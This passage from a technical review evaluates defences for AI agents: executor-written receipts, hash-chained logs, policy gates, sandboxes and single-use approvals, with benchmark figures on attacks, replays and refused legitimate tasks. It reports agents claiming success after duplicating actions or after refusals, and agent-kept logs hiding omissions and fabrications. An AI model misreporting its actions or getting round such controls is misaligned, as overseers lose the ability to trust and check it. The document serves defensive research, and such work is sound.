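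Schrock's draft is stricter than the decision table above. Once a request may have reached the provider, it forbids another attempt until reconciliation, apparently even with the original key, whereas Liu and colleagues consider a retry under a valid key justified. Their rule seems better when a team has tested the provider's keys, since the repeat is then safe and often returns the missing result. Schrock's is better when the team has only the provider's assurance that the keys work. The draft has one author, who works at a company that builds such software, and its tests come from the same team.

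### Who writes the record

The executor should write the receipt, not the agent, because the executor makes the call and receives the provider's reply. The agent sees only what its tools return, and an attacker can mislead it. In Li's LIMBO tests, agents usually reported success after duplicating an action.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, make the argument more precise. If the component that plans an action can also carry it out and record it, its record is merely its own testimony. They separate planning, approval, execution and recording, and prove that every lasting change has a record made beforehand, provided that:

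1. only the executor's credentials can make such changes;
2. before each change, the executor has to send an entry to a separate recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement;
3. nobody has stolen the recorder's signing key.

Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so altering or removing an old entry breaks the chain. In tests of 10,000 trials for each type of attack, the checking program rejected every altered record and every change that had bypassed approval. Rhodes and Kang say this result follows from the design and confirms only that the mechanism works. The whole process added about 2.7 milliseconds, increasing the time for a simple call from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds and for a batch of 50 parallel calls from 61.2 to 63.9. Rhodes and Kang both work for the company behind the design, and the prototype ran on one machine.

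The proof establishes only what the executor was about to do, because the entry comes before the change. If the executor crashes straight after the acknowledgement, the log contains a validly signed entry for a refund that never happened, so a later receipt still has to record the outcome. The proof also fails if a credential leaks, because someone can then make changes without creating an entry.

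A shop can catch some of these cases by comparing its receipts every day with the provider's list of refunds. A refund without a receipt may come from a colleague working by hand or from a stolen credential. Two refunds for one receipt suggest that the network delivered the request twice.

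## What a complete system gained and what it cost

Most of the experiments so far tested one mechanism at a time. Jing combined several of them and measured what each addition changed. The system sits between an agent and Windows, so its actions are commands and file changes, not refunds. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", where "ask" means a person must approve the action. An executor rechecks the approval and runs the action. An auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

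Jing wrote 313 test cases and froze them before evaluating any version:

- 54 legitimate tasks;
- 74 openly dangerous operations;
- 122 attempts to get a dangerous operation past the gate;
- 31 actions changed after approval, or sent with a forged or reused approval;
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file or a log that the system can't write to.

Five of the eight configurations show the main steps. The attack column leaves out five attempts that could never have run.

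| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Openly dangerous operations allowed | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Basic gate | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Full architecture, rechecking file bytes | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

An attack "succeeded" if the system permitted it, even if it did no damage. Jing also counts "ask" as permission, in case an agent approves its own request. This is pessimistic because the real system treats an unanswered question as a refusal.

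The main result is the fall from 98.3% to 7.7%. The next column, which Jing labels "false allow", shows a weaker result. Its percentages are consistent with shares of the 74 openly dangerous cases, and the system let through nearly a quarter of those even with every control switched on.

### How much the sandbox contributed

The last two configurations differ only in the sandbox, which limits where a command can write, regardless of the gate's decision. The sandbox therefore accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. Jing warns that crediting this drop to the architecture would overstate its effect.

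The 7.7% comes from a model that predicts the sandbox's behaviour. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the attack cases in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. The close match is a coincidence, because the model had predicted 3.0% for the same 66 cases, and none of the five cases it expected to take effect was among the five that did. Of the five that did, three deleted files inside the workspace, and the agent's own temporary files had contaminated another. Only one, a deletion outside the workspace, was a real escape. This sandbox restricted deletion less thoroughly than writing.

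A paired test gives better evidence. Jing ran the same cases with the sandbox on and off. In 51.1% of 88 usable pairs, the sandbox refused an action that otherwise ran, and the reverse never happened. (During the first attempt without the sandbox, two test cases reached the live installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.)

The executor, however, has to send a refund from outside the sandbox. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested this arrangement with a coding agent, some of whose tasks required it to upload a report:

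| Arrangement | Attack runs that did harm | Legitimate runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 33% | 100% |
| Guard that checks proposed actions | 17% | 100% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 50% |
| Both, with approved requests sent from outside the sandbox | 11% | 100% |
| The same, with a check for secrets in the request | 6% | 100% |

The sandbox alone blocked every attack, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. Sending approved requests from outside the sandbox restored the uploads and also allowed some of the harm, because the sender checked each request's destination but not its contents. For a refund, this would mean checking the payment provider but not the amount.

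In a later test, Singh and Srinivasa allowed only messages that matched an approved text exactly. This blocked both attack runs, but also both legitimate runs, whose messages had a line break written differently. After each of the four refusals, the agent reported that it had published the message. Converting messages to a standard form before the check let the legitimate ones through and still blocked the attacks. These are small tests with one model on tasks the researchers wrote themselves, so the pattern matters more than the percentages.

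### What the executor's own checks added

The fourth configuration in Jing's table added a recheck of file bytes, which changed neither of the attack columns and affected only the 31 cases about approvals. An earlier version had compared the request with its digest but had not checked the file that the request would run, so someone could replace the file after approval. Rechecking the file just before running it raised the share of these cases that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. In a test of seven altered actions, two deleted a decoy file before the recheck was added, and none ran afterwards.

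Making each approval valid for a single use raised the share of replays blocked from 77.8% to 100%. The executor itself records the use, so a failure in a later clean-up step can't make the approval usable again.

These gains are the ones most clearly due to the executor. They rest on few cases, and one case out of 31 moves the rate by about three points. They also show why a team needs a separate test for each kind of failure, because a team that measured only the attacks on the gate would have concluded that rechecking the file did nothing.

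### Why review missed four defects

The replaceable file and the reusable approval were two of four defects that Jing found by running the benchmark. Design review had found none of them. Each concerned what the program did when it ran, which can differ from what its design describes:

- An undefined variable made two parts of the code for structured requests fail every time. The system turned the error into a refusal, so it looked stricter when in fact the feature was dead.
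- The log lost entries, but only when several processes wrote to it at once.
- The digest check worked correctly on the request, but didn't cover the file.
- A reused approval produced an ordinary "allow". The fault became visible only when a test presented a used approval again.

An ordinary code-checking tool can often flag an undefined variable, so this is a reason to supplement review with tests that try to cause damage.

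Tests can fail silently too. After a code change, one of the deliberate faults stopped taking effect, so the share of faults in which the system safely refused to act appeared to fall from 87.5% to 81.2%, although the system was no worse. Repairing the test brought the figure back to 87.5%, which means the system still did not refuse for one fault in eight.

### Legitimate work that the system refused

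The deployed system refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks (6 of 54). With so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from 5.2% to 22.2%. The first estimate was higher, at 20.4%, because the sandbox model had misclassified five read-only operations as writes.

The gate caused none of the six refusals. It allowed work in the workspace and the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder, so some tasks passed the gate and then failed in the sandbox. Aligning the two lists would probably remove some of these refusals without weakening either control. An executor can have the same problem if the policy engine approves refunds in a currency that the executor's account can't use.

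Other restricted agents show a similar drop in completed tasks. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under increasingly strict operating-system rules. The strictest rules limited network access, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Under these rules, every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completion rate but the largest rise in cost.

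Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under those rules, so some of the loss was unavoidable. For GPT-5.6 Luna, removing administrator rights caused most of the loss, cutting its success rate from 71.9% to 56.6%. Adding all the other restrictions lowered it only to 53.9%. Davidovich and colleagues note that some of the original graders rejected valid solutions, which slightly exaggerates the losses.

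Refusals can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline whose booking tools carry out any well-formed change, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Four fixed checks before each change raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the paper did not repeat that test. The checks helped because they stopped changes that would have spoiled the task, such as wrongly cancelling a booking, and let the agent try something else.

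Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which was right all 161 times it refused a change. Another check was right in only 5% of its refusals. A single refusal rate for the whole system would hide that difference, so a team should review each check's refusals separately.

### A log that slows down and loses entries

Jing's system searches its log to find approvals, so it slows down as the log grows. At 50,000 entries, which a few hundred decisions a day would produce in a month or two, finding the newest entry took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the log backwards cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. The gate's advertised delay of 4 to 6 milliseconds was measured with an empty log. An indexed database table, like the one that stores artefacts in the refund example, avoids searching every entry.

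The lost entries were more serious. When the tests ran one after another, the log contained every step of every action. With several processes writing at once, entries disappeared:

| Processes writing at once | Entries lost before the fix | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The fix makes each process wait for a lock, write its entry in one piece and force it to disk, so a write takes about 4.5 times as long. The program that reads the log had also been skipping damaged lines without reporting them, and the system now needs a separate check to count them.

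A crash can cause losses that are even harder to notice. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a policy engine that stores each decision in a hash chain before answering. Across 70 runs, most with a deliberate fault, clients sent 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached a client was in the log. Shaw then let the database confirm each entry before it was on disk. Over five runs, crashes erased the entries for seven decisions that clients had already received. The chain still passed its integrity check, because the missing entries were the newest and no remaining entry pointed back to them.

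Storing the decision first took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. It limited each customer organisation to a median of 58.5 decisions a second if 99% of answers had to arrive within half a second. That is ample for most shops' refunds but could slow a large group of busy agents. Shaw built and ran both the system and the test, using one laptop. The full set of protections in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, which covers more than logging, reduced capacity even more. According to Shaw, a system with all of these protections handled about one-seventh as many actions as a version that carried on when a check failed.

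Neither a lock nor a hash chain helps if the component that writes the log leaves something out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28.

### Telling a model to ask first

Instructing a model to require approval did not work as well as this machinery. Jing tested three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) with an instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times, and together they let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Repeated runs of a case gave the same answer only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

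The 78.1% overstates how often the models ignored their instructions, because Jing counts a request for approval as permission here too, even though the prompt required the models to ask. One model was scored as permitting 100% of dangerous operations, yet it had asked for approval in 32.7% of all its decisions. The 78.1% therefore describes a system in which nobody independent answers those requests.

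It also can't be compared directly with the full system's 7.7%, because the models were tested on a sample of 150 cases and the system on all 313. When Jing compared attacks on the gate alone, the models let through 89.8% to 100%, but these figures combine five answers by majority vote, while the system gave one answer per case. The models also had no sandbox, so the full architecture without one, at 30.8%, is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still wide. On the 30 legitimate tasks in the sample, the models did better than the system, with at most one failure each.

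Other studies find that instructions help some models and not others. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The models lacked some of the facts they needed to apply those rules, so even perfect obedience might not have been enough. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested two models on 200 security incidents. The same policy text slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but sharply increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Enforcing the policy in ordinary code reduced the risk without reducing how much of the task the models covered.

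### Similar systems tested by other teams

Jing alone designed the system, wrote the benchmark and ran the tests on one Windows machine. The tests also start from a ready-made action, so they don't show how a working agent responds to a refusal. Results from other teams are therefore more useful than more precise figures from these tests.

The closest match is the system in *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026). Its policy engine and executor divide the work as in the refund example, and it also keeps sensitive data out of the agent's reach. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 0.64%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. In a separate test, the executor rejected all 25 invalid approvals, including altered and replayed ones, and accepted all four valid ones.

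Every attack that still succeeded used an action that the policy allowed but aimed it at the wrong person or object. Ma and Schmid recovered some of the lost work by adding a short, fixed suggestion to each refusal, such as saving a draft and requesting approval. In a sample of 50 attacked tasks, this raised completion from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded.

Ma and Schmid also tested Faramesh, which reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo only to 22.9%. This is consistent with Fatmi's better results, which concerned actions without a permit, because AgentDojo tests whether the agent does something harmful, with or without a permit. Faramesh might have done better with a different policy, since Ma and Schmid were comparing it with their own system and ran it through an adapter they had set up.

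Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with written rules, also did worse when others adapted it. Singh and Srinivasa report that in its developers' tests on AgentDojo, the success rate on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, from 79.4% to 76.3%. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to command-line agents, where it cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which that was measured. *INFUSE* limits this finding to its own adaptation. A team that adopts such a system should still measure refusals on its own tasks, because good results with one set of tools may not carry over to another.
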